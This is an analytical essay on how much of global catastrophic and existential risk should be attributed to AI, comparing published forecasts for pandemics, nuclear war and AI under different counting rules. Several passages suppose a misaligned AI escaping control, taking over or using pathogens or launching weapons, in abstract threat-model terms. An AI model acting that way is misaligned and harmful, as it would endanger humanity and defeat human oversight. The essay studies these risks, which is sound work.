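The fractions look more alike than the evidence justifies. The rows cover different events and capabilities, and they aren't independent, since the Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti run a forecasting survey. The ranges are also very wide. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15%, the same as the central estimate without AI, to 13%.

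In this comparison, AI makes epidemics more frequent but no deadlier. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic with or without AI, with 10 million, about 0.1% of humanity, near the top of the range. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year, and AI would account for 96% of them. The 50,000 figure is an average over possible attacks, and the report doesn't estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe.

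The least certain inputs may be how many people have the necessary skills and how many of them want to use those skills for harm. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s was the anthrax letters of 2001. Two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes ranged from tens of thousands down to fewer than a hundred once expertise was considered. David Manheim, who had doubted that AI-made pandemics were as dangerous as the 2023 model assumed, suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people who study terrorism should start by asking why it is so rare.

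If very few people now have the skills to start an epidemic, the risk without AI is lower than Righetti thinks, and an AI system that could teach those skills would account for nearly all of the total risk. But if almost nobody wants to start one, the total stays small whatever AI can teach, even if AI accounts for nearly all of it.

### Whether biology could be half of AI risk

The 80% is the share of epidemic risk that depends on AI. The share of AI risk that involves biology has a different denominator and could be far smaller or far larger.

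An online forum debate considered how much of AI risk is biological. Metaculus's forecasts for the separate causes of catastrophe added up to 132% at the time, and the person who started the debate treated the extra 32 points as overlap. The forecast for biotechnology was 27%. The poster guessed that AI would also be a cause in half of biotechnology catastrophes, concluded that almost half of AI risk might be biological, and thought this suspiciously high. With Metaculus's more recent figures of 23% for biotechnology and 25% for AI, the same guess gives 46%. The 132% total, like the later total of 112%, is only weak evidence of overlap, and no data supported the guess of half.

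Estimates of the overlap ranged from almost total to almost none. One participant put it at nearly 100% in the near and medium term, because biological weapons seemed to be the only way AI would have a decent chance of exterminating humanity. They also thought that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, and that an AI system would struggle to start a nuclear war because people have to launch the weapons.

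Manheim disagreed on both counts. He didn't think it was obvious that a designed disease could kill everyone while people were trying to stop it, so he didn't consider near-term misuse of AI in biology an existential risk. He also thought narrow AI would speed up defences. He expected a much more powerful hostile system to have many ways of taking over, so blocking the biological route would hardly slow it down. He considered the danger from AI-assisted biological weapons real but far less than half of the total.

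Another participant divided the cases by whether people or the AI were in charge. If people use AI to make a pathogen, one could call that biological risk. If a misaligned AI uses a pathogen, the participant considered the pathogen an incidental detail, and compared the situation to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, whose opponent can predict that they will lose but not which moves he will make.

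That analogy works only if the AI could take over without biotechnology. Otherwise, biotechnology is a but-for cause of the takeover. The participants therefore disagreed partly about technology and partly about which category to use.

They were also discussing disasters of different sizes. The calculation that gave almost half used forecasts of catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, while Manheim and the participant who put the overlap near 100% were talking about extinction. Half looks much too high for existential risk on at least one set of estimates. In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), Ajeya Cotra puts the risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. When a reader asked whether the biology figure included pandemics made with AI, Cotra guessed that it included AI-assisted misuse and accidents.

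If the 80% from the epidemic study applied to Cotra's 1–3%, which is a bold assumption because those epidemics are much smaller, counting that part as AI risk would add 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points to the AI total. Biological misuse and accidents would then make up roughly 3% to 11% of the enlarged total. AI could therefore be behind most biological risk even if that risk were only a small part of AI risk. This share excludes takeovers that use a pathogen, which Cotra presumably counts in the 20–30%.

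Newer forecasts don't settle whether AI-assisted pandemics count as AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in September 2026, on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. The models' median forecasts are an 8.5% chance that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 6% chance of one in which AI is the "proximate cause". The institute's panel of human experts had given 4.2% and 2% earlier in the year. AI's share is therefore 71% for the models and 48% for the experts. If an attacker learned the skills from a chatbot, the proximate cause could be the attacker rather than the chatbot, in which case the pandemic would count only toward the total. The dashboard also has a separate forecast for human-caused epidemics, which it groups with AI-related incidents, so adding it to the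 AI catastrophe figure would risk double-counting.

### The system that does the damage and the system that directs it

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, goes further than anyone in the forum debate and argues that biotechnology could create so much risk that superintelligence would add little. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, separates the "peripheral system" that acts on the world, such as a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal, from the "central system" that directs it, which can be a person, a computer or both. An asteroid has no central system. Stalin, whose intelligence was ordinary, could have a million people killed in two years because he had the Soviet security apparatus, and he could not have done so in Switzerland.

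This is close to the instrument rule. Sotos's practical reason for it is that a measure that makes a weapon harder to misuse works against every possible user, including a superintelligence, which would still have to wait for physical supplies. The paper also argues that people using "savant" software, meaning programs that far exceed humans in only one or a few fields, could threaten civilisation with biotechnology before a superintelligence exists.

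Sotos supposes that N people are able to end civilisation and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does is:

ln(0.5) / [N × ln(1 − P)]

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until civilisation ends is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist would shorten this by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median would be 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

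Few people who worry about superintelligence think it would be only as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also tries a 5% annual chance, which makes the superintelligence equivalent to 50,000 biologists. Added to a world with 3,000 capable biologists, it would cut the median from 231 years to about 13 and account for 94% of the annual risk. Sotos replies that 50,000 dangerous people are likelier than murderous software and would come sooner. Even in a world with 50,000 such people, though, the superintelligence would raise the annual risk from about 5% to nearly 10%, so about half of the risk would disappear without it.

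The conclusion holds if people alone are almost certain to destroy civilisation first. If they had a 99% chance of doing so within twenty years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point to the risk in that time. Sotos thinks the threat from people is growing quickly but has no estimate of how large it is.

Sotos's argument about timing is also weaker than it looks. It holds that savant software for biology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in every field. But a single system could become good at biology and everything else at about the same time, and the model that matched the virologists in 2025 was general-purpose.

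A biological catastrophe that happens before superintelligence may still count toward AI's share of existential risk. Sotos expects savant software to help people find the most dangerous microbes, so under the but-for rule some of this earlier risk is AI risk. How much depends on what counts as AI, since Sotos's examples of savants range from protein-folding predictors to pocket calculators.

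## War that AI starts or worsens, in RAND's assessments and nuclear forecasts

AI's part in a war is usually harder to isolate than its part in a pandemic, because a government that goes to war after its AI systems misread a rival might have gone to war anyway. Researchers have mostly handled this by either describing AI's effect on war without quantifying it or sorting possible wars by who fights them.

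### A chapter for AI and a part in three others

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years, which the research organisation RAND produced for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) has separate chapters on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Under AI, its summary first lists the amplification of risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, then dangers specific to AI, such as the disempowerment of humanity. A nuclear war that AI set off could therefore appear in two chapters, and so could a pandemic made with AI's help, because the pandemic chapter includes synthetic biology.

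This causes no double-counting, because Willis and colleagues never add the hazards together. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and give it no probability, and their figures for other hazards have no common unit. A supereruption has a chance of about 1 in 15,000 each year, while published estimates of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. The drawback is that readers can't tell from the assessment whether AI accounts for a tenth of the danger of nuclear war or most of it.

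Anyone who filled in the missing numbers and added up the chapters could easily count an AI-triggered war twice. An estimator could avoid this by using the split in one of the assessment's charts, which plots "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from "AI's effects on existing risks". They could count only the first as AI risk and leave the second in the other hazards, or count both as AI risk and subtract the second from the other hazards.

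For planning, it helps to list a nuclear war started by AI under both AI risk and nuclear war. The measures against AI risk include human oversight of high-stakes AI decisions and the ability to roll back a system that misbehaves. The entry for AI under response and recovery is "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. But survivors of such a war would need the stockpiled food and medical supplies listed under nuclear war.

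AI can also worsen a war it didn't start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a model that divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and a technology can affect more than one of these. Suppose AI doubled the chance of nuclear war and doubled the chance that such a war would permanently ruin civilisation. The existential risk from nuclear war would be four times as high, so three-quarters of that risk would depend on AI, even though half the wars would have happened anyway.

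### Extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering

In 2025 RAND published a second report, on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens, or geoengineering, here meaning deliberate damage to the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found that extinction caused by AI was possible but extremely difficult. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone and considered pandemics a bigger threat. They thought a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, and that robots would need much more development before an AI system could use them to spread pathogens.

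A nuclear winter that left survivors could still be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered, so RAND's finding is only weak evidence about the wider existential risk from a nuclear war that AI starts.

The instrument rule would count almost no extinction risk as AI risk. Extinction by nuclear weapons would count as nuclear risk, extinction by pathogen as pandemic risk, and extinction by geoengineering as climate risk. Under the but-for rule, all three would count as AI risk if people would not have caused a similar disaster without AI. People who agree on how likely each scenario is could therefore put AI's share at 0% or 100%, depending on the rule they use. The takeover-only rule would give a figure in between if AI acted outside human control in some cases and under human direction in others.

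A table could have an empty row for AI even if AI were dangerous, because software can only kill people by acting on the physical world, and most tables already have rows for the most obvious ways of killing billions of people. Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are real, tangible concerns, more so to him than "AI doom". He treats these as separate dangers, although two of the three routes in his own study involve AI causing a pandemic or nuclear war.

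A few kinds of war would still count as AI risk under the instrument rule. If autonomous drones killed a tenth of humanity, for example, AI would be the weapon. The 2023 chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* considers whether military AI is a global catastrophic risk in its own right or contributes to other military risks. It focuses on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and on the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons.

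### Nuclear forecasts without a category for AI

The largest survey of nuclear experts' forecasts also classifies disasters by the weapon used. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Experts and superforecasters answered the survey, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, between March and August 2024.

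| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

A disaster of this size is about one-eightieth the size of a global catastrophe, so these figures can't go directly into a table of existential risks. They are also hard to reconcile with earlier forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, a different group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of a far smaller disaster by 2045, and the five-year difference in end dates is unlikely to explain the gap.

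Forecasts of narrower nuclear events vary even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Even if AI changed the risk of nuclear war by a large factor, disagreements of that size could make the effect hard to detect.

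Williams and colleagues also asked what would be the primary cause of a nuclear catastrophe if one happened. Participants divided 100% among Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and "other". These categories count each disaster only once, but none is specifically for AI. If an Indian AI system mistook a satellite launch for a Pakistani attack and war followed, most participants would presumably have put it under India and Pakistan.

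Another set of questions covered three ways a nuclear weapon might explode outside a test, and AI could lead to any of them. In an accidental detonation, safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without orders from leaders, which seems to include a launch by an AI system acting on its own. In an inadvertent detonation, leaders retaliate against an attack that isn't happening, perhaps because AI misread sensor data. In a deliberate detonation, leaders decide to use a weapon based on accurate information, such as an AI system's correct advice that a first strike would succeed.

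The median expert would quadruple their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if a deliberate detonation happened by 2030, and triple it if an inadvertent one did. An accidental detonation would leave the median forecast unchanged, partly because some participants expected the shock to make governments more careful. Judging by these answers, a detonation that happened because AI deceived or advised leaders would be a worse sign than one that AI set off by mistake.

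In their written reasons, some participants who discussed accidents mentioned AI vulnerabilities in increasingly digital nuclear systems. Others thought automation could cause an inadvertent launch through software bugs or cyberattacks, and those who gave the highest probabilities for such a launch listed AI in nuclear command among their concerns. These forecasters evidently included some AI-caused wars in their nuclear forecasts, so adding those forecasts to an AI forecast that also covers such wars counts some of the risk twice, though the survey doesn't show how much.

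### How much AI changes the chance of nuclear war

One question in the survey comes close to measuring AI's contribution. Participants estimated how much the risk of nuclear catastrophe would fall if the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and then halted the uses they judged too dangerous. The median expert estimated a 20% reduction, and the median superforecaster 7%. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries.

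For someone who starts at 5%, a 20% reduction brings the risk down to 4%, so the danger that the policy removes had raised the risk by a quarter. AI's gross contribution could be larger than this, since the policy leaves out four nuclear-armed states, permits many uses of AI in nuclear systems and does nothing about AI's effects on politics or conventional war. It could also be smaller, because some of the benefit might come from the negotiations themselves, which could calm the five governments whatever they decided about AI. AI's net contribution could be lower than its gross contribution if AI also prevents wars.

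Nor can the 20% be treated as AI's slice of nuclear risk, with other slices for other causes. The survey covered six general policies, including a crisis hotline network and reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental launch. The experts' median reductions for the six add up to 94%, but the median expert thought that all six together would only halve the risk. Experts probably expected several of the policies to prevent the same wars. A better hotline, for instance, might stop a war that began with an AI system's false alarm. (The superforecasters' reductions add up to 43%, almost the same as the 42% they gave for the whole package.)

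There appears to be no published estimate from 2025 or 2026 of how much AI changes the total chance of nuclear war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters from Metaculus judged whether measures to build trust over AI in nuclear command would succeed, rather than whether war would happen. In November 2025 RAND publicised an article in which its researchers set out six ways AI could cause a major war and argued that AI probably wouldn't cause one.

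Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more worried. They argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might let AI make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI's military value is also harder to measure than that of missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they would win. The paper lists war and loss of control over AI as separate dangers of such a race, so an estimate that counts only AI takeover would leave out an ordinary AI-driven war.

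They also discuss a fear that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these detection methods, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. The 2024 nuclear survey gives these concerns little support. The median participant would not have changed their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if better detection made American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines significantly less reliable by 2030.

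AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could help monitor arms-control agreements, reduce misperception, and let countries make commitments that others could trust. Nobody has quantified these benefits either, so even whether AI raises or lowers the overall risk of nuclear war is a matter of judgement.

### AI catastrophe after a major war

War could also make an AI catastrophe more likely. In the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants, Rosenberg and colleagues had both groups estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if major powers declared war by 2030, and if they did not.

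| Group | Chance of the war | AI catastrophe if war | AI catastrophe if no war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| Sceptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

If war caused the whole difference, ruling it out until 2030 would lower the concerned group's AI risk from about 21.3% to 18.9%. War would then be a but-for cause of about 11% of their AI risk, and of only about 1% of the sceptics'. (Ord guessed that great-power war contributes a tenth of total existential risk, but over a century.)

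The actual effect could be much smaller. As with the forecasts about AI's virology skill, the answers may reflect what people would infer from news of the war as well as what the war would cause. The question's wording allowed either reading, and Rosenberg and colleagues think, based on participants' written reasons and discussions, that most considered everything the war would imply. For example, a war might be a sign that governments were already racing recklessly to build AI, and preventing the war would not remove that danger.

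A large gap can arise even if war has no effect on what AI does. Suppose, for example, that a reckless AI race makes both war and AI catastrophe more likely.

| | Reckless race | No reckless race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 25% | 75% |
| Major war by 2030 | 30% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, with or without war | 50% | 10% |

The chance of war is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 5%, or 11.25%. Two-thirds of that comes from the reckless race, so the chance of an AI catastrophe after a war is ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 10%, or about 37%. Without a war, it is about 18%. These figures are close to the concerned group's answers, but a peace treaty that prevented every war would leave AI risk unchanged at 20%.

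AI could also cause war. If AI had become powerful enough by 2030 to alarm rival governments into fighting, the war would be evidence of how advanced AI was. Under the study's but-for rule, a nuclear war that AI set off could itself count as the AI catastrophe if civilisation never recovered. But war can also slow AI by destroying chip factories or cutting off their supplies, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

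Using group medians adds some uncertainty. The concerned group gave a 30% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and put the chance of AI catastrophe at 22% if it did and 10% if it did not. A single person with those views would put the overall chance of AI catastrophe at 13.6%, well below the group's forecast of 20%. The figures for a major war are much more consistent, but they still combine different people's answers.

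To estimate the effect of war itself, forecasters would need to count only what the war would cause, as Williams and colleagues instructed them to do for policies. In that survey's first round, which asked about events such as wars and invasions, participants' forecasts could also reflect what an event would reveal. The median expert would triple their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe after a conflict between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year, but part of that increase may reflect what the conflict would reveal about the two countries.

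### The strike on the school in Minab

AI's part in a strike can be hard to establish even afterwards. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

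Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The instrument rule would count the deaths as casualties of conventional war, and the takeover-only rule would exclude them from AI risk because nobody has suggested that an AI system escaped control. Whether they count under the but-for rule depends on facts still in dispute. If old intelligence had marked the building as a military target, human planners might have made the same mistake without AI. But they might also have worked through far fewer targets a day and had time to notice the school.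 A human could have approved the strike in either case, so Amodei's point about the final decision doesn't settle whether the children would have died without AI.

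## AI's share when the same rules are applied to every estimate

Published estimates put AI's share of total risk between 24% and 71%. The estimators disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they also asked about different events, used different end dates and followed different counting rules. In the table, "unclear" means the published wording doesn't specify the rule. A dash means the source gives no total, so AI's share can't be calculated.

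| Estimate | Event | By | Rule as published | AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | Unclear | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | Close to takeover-only | 10% | 16.7% | 60% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe | 2100 | Unclear | 2.13% | 9.05% | 24% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Unclear | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |
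| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Unclear | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly worse future | Ten years after powerful AI | Takeover listed separately | 22% | 46% | 48% |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 2100 | All AI-related disasters | 11.7% | – | – |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics | Extinction or collapse | 2100 | But-for | 0.12% | – | – |
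| Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned | Extinction or collapse | 2100 | But-for | 20% | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | No date | Unclear, probably broad | 5% | – | – |
| Metaculus, 2025–26 | Global catastrophe | 2100 | Unclear ("principally") | 8.8% | 35% | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Global catastrophe | 2050 | Proximate cause | 2% | 4.2% | 48% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | Global catastrophe | 2050 | Proximate cause | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |

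The choice of event and end date can matter more than any counting rule. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is more than 160 times the sceptics'. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing at least one of these, and the concerned group gave it 40%.

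Comparisons between studies also need care. Hadshar writes that Ord and the tournament's superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, though not on their size. That is roughly true of nuclear war and natural disasters, but Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it about five times as dangerous. Hadshar also lists the tournament's AI forecasts beside researcher Joe Carlsmith's 5% estimate and a 5.8% estimate inferred from figures published by the philanthropic Future Fund. These two estimates cover only loss of control, whereas some tournament participants were thinking of super-pathogens and wars that AI provokes.

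### Adding the disasters that depend on AI

Call the AI row A, the total T, and everything else B, so that B = T − A. If a fraction f of B would not have happened without AI, AI's but-for share is:

(A + fB) / T

For Ord, A is 10, T is 16.7 and B is 6.7. B is his published total minus A, which is less than the 9.0 that his other rows add up to. AI's share is 60% if f is 0, 80% if f is 0.5, and 92% if f is 0.8.

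The right value of f depends on what B contains. The 2025 epidemic study implied that 80% of the risk from human-caused epidemics would depend on AI once a model matched top virologists. Nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 thought that halting the riskiest uses of AI in nuclear command would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%. Neither number describes existential risk, so using them here is a bold extrapolation. Applying them to Ord's rows for engineered pandemics and nuclear war raises AI's share of the sum of his rows from 53% to 67%. But his rows for "other" and "unforeseen" risks make up 59% of his non-AI risk, and nobody knows how much of that depends on AI. If all of it does, AI's share rises to 95%.

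Applying the same two fractions to the Metaculus estimates raises AI's share of the summed causes only from 22% to 43%. Nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics, which can all happen without AI, make up nearly half of the non-AI risk there because the event being forecast is the death of a tenth of humanity. An f of 0.8 is therefore probably too high for any estimate of global catastrophe.

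The formula works only if the AI row leaves out the disasters that f adds. The invented forecaster has 8 points of risk, 3 of which need both AI and a pathogen. Under the takeover-only rule, her AI row is 5 and two of the other 3 points depend on AI, so the formula gives (5 + 2)/8, or 87.5%. Under the instrument rule, her AI row is 4 and three of the other 4 points depend on AI, which again gives 87.5%. Under the but-for rule, however, her AI row is already 7. Adding the AI-dependent part of her pandemic row would give (7 + 3)/8, or 125%, because it counts the same 3 points twice.

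Double-counting is harder to spot when the result stays below 100%. The concerned group's 20% already includes every catastrophe that would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. Suppose their total for all causes was 25%, which would make AI's but-for share 80%. Applying an f of 0.5 to the other 5 points would raise that share to 90%, but this would be a mistake because, by definition, none of the risk in those 5 points depends on AI.

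### Taking misuse and AI-worsened disasters out

The opposite correction produces a takeover-only share. Call m the fraction of AI's figure that comes from misuse, and from wars, pandemics and other disasters that AI made worse while people stayed in control. The share is then:

(1 − m)A / T

Four sources give a rough idea of m, which is 51% in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, 52% of the 46% total in Christiano's breakdown, 53% for the sceptics and 3% for the concerned group. The three figures near half are less comparable than they look because Christiano's includes permanent dystopias, while the sceptics' covers only people using AI to kill everyone.

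Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, so a half is a fair guess for the m of the tournament's superforecasters. The tournament's AI experts were more worried than the sceptics and less worried than the concerned group, so their m could be between 3% and a half. Ord's m is close to zero, because his 10% seems to cover only loss of control. For Metaculus, the upper limit is 65%, the essay's figure for all AI-related catastrophes, including those from which humanity recovers. The 2008 survey and the 2026 forecasts have no comparable figure, so the next table covers the full range from zero to a half.

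| Estimate | Takeover-only | As published | But-for, f = 0.5 | But-for, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 13–26% | 26% | 63% | 85% |
| Ord | 60% | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 12% | 24% | 62% | 85% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 19% | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 25–48% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Christiano | 48% | 48% | 74% | 90% |
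| Metaculus | 9–25% | 25% | 63% | 85% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 24–48% | 48% | 74% | 90% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 35–71% | 71% | 85% | 94% |

The two but-for columns assume that the forecasters left AI-dependent disasters out of the AI row. If the forecasters included those disasters, the published share is already the but-for share. The superforecasters' range for extinction is therefore 19% to 38% if the AI question is read broadly, to cover those disasters, and 38% to 88% if it is read narrowly. A figure above 46% is also possible only if AI contributes to some of the risk that the superforecasters did not assign to a named cause.

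For the other estimates, different assumptions matter most. Ord's range of 60% to 92% depends almost entirely on his "other" and "unforeseen" rows. The tournament experts' range of 25% to 90% is also harder to interpret because the 3% and the 6% come from different groups of experts. Metaculus's range of 9% to 85% depends mainly on whether forecasters think a cult's AI-designed virus results "principally" from AI, and the mixture of other dangers makes the top of the range unlikely. The 2026 panel's range of 24% to 90% and the AI models' range of 35% to 94% both depend on whether a chatbot that taught an attacker counts as a proximate cause. The 2008 questionnaire had too little wording to narrow its range of 13% to 85%. Christiano published his breakdown, so his range of 48% to 90% depends only on how much of the war, terrorism and dystopia in his total would have happened without AI.

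The but-for rule adds a fraction f of the remaining risk to AI's published share s, giving s + f(1 − s). With f at 0.8, every estimate falls between 85% and 94%, but this isn't evidence of agreement, because even a published share of zero would become 80%. The takeover-only rule keeps the estimators' disagreements and may widen them. The superforecasters and experts are 12 points apart on AI's published share of extinction risk, but could be 29 points apart under the takeover-only rule.

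### Subtracting the disasters that AI prevents

All of these shares are gross, so they ignore any disasters that AI prevents. The numbers needed for a net share appear in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), a paper on whether it would be safer to build superintelligent AI sooner or later. McAleese separates state risks, which build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from step risks, which come with a single event such as the invention of a technology. Nuclear war and asteroids are state risks, while superintelligent AI, engineered pathogens and nanotechnology are step risks.

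McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this chance by about 1 percentage point. By Ord's figures, a year's delay adds only 0.003 percentage points of state risk, so if there were no other dangers, the delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

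The other step risks are much larger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, other risks and unforeseen risks combine to about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the 1 point by which a year's delay reduces AI risk. The two would be equal only if all 8 points fell within about eight years. That might happen if AI sped up technology in general, but then delaying AI would delay those risks too. The weakest number is the 1 point a year, which assumes that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. If it took 500, a year's delay would reduce AI risk by 0.1 points, only slightly more than the 0.08 points it adds from other risks.

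According to McAleese, an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to end all the other dangers. AI's net contribution to existential risk therefore depends on when superintelligence arrives. The next table uses Ord's figures, which give a combined risk of 8.7% over a century from dangers other than AI if those dangers are independent.

| Case | Risk with AI | Risk without AI | Net contribution | Net share |
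|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives last and prevents nothing | 17.8% | 8.7% | 9.1 | 51% |
| AI arrives first and ends the other dangers | 10% | 8.7% | 1.3 | 13% |
| As above, but AI's own risk is 5% | 5% | 8.7% | −3.7 | −74% |
| As above, but AI's own risk is 32% | 32% | 8.7% | 23.3 | 73% |
| AI's own risk is 10%, and half the other risk needs AI | 10% | 4.4% | 5.6 | 56% |

In the last four rows, AI's gross share is 100% because it is the only risk left. Its net share is negative whenever AI adds less risk than it removes.

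The 32% comes from McAleese's own model, in which the risk is 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022 and falls by 1 point for each year it is built later. The risk would be 32% in 2040, about when the paper's forecasts expected superintelligence, and would not fall to Ord's 10% until 2062. McAleese uses both figures without reconciling them, and AI's net share is 13% or 73% depending on which is used.

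The last row combines the two corrections. If half of the other risk would not exist without AI, a world without AI faces less risk, and AI gets less credit for preventing it. An estimator who credits AI with stopping engineered pandemics also has to estimate how many of them AI would have made possible.

AI's net share depends mostly on the assumption that a superintelligence would end every other danger. Weaker systems that design vaccines or catch outbreaks early would remove only part of the 8.7 points, leaving the net share somewhere between the first two rows.

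### Whether the inputs are too uncertain for the rule to matter

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. If so, there seems little point in deciding which risk category a few percentage points belong in.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) makes a more specific version of this argument in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The argument rests on the optimizer's curse. When people make many uncertain estimates and pick the highest, they have probably overestimated the one they picked. In the post, titotal simulates a researcher who examines 100 threats. Most of the true risks are tiny, and each estimate has about a 68% chance of being within a factor of 100 of the truth. Over thousands of runs, the typical overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold,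 compared with about 1,000-fold when there were only ten threats.

The curse affects some threats more than others. In another simulation, half the threats were "grounded", with errors of around a factor of 10, and half were "speculative", with errors of around a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, but the post does not conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger, because that depends on how confident Ord is in each number.

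Those error sizes are plausible. If the 2022 tournament forecasts that Grilo analysed follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviations are about 1.7 orders of magnitude for AI and 1.1 for nuclear weapons, close to the 2 and 1 in the simulation. Disagreement among forecasters is only a rough guide to their error, but here it supports the idea that AI estimates contain more error than nuclear ones.

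The assumption about true risks is harder to defend. In the main simulation, each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of posing a true risk of 1% or more, so the chance that any of the 100 threats does is about 1 in 1,000. titotal chose this scale so that the top estimates would come out at a few per cent, like published ones, and acknowledges that the distribution of true risks is where the argument is most likely to fail. Someone who already believes that large dangers are this rare should distrust a 10% estimate, but the simulation assumes that rarity and so gives no independent reason to believe in it.

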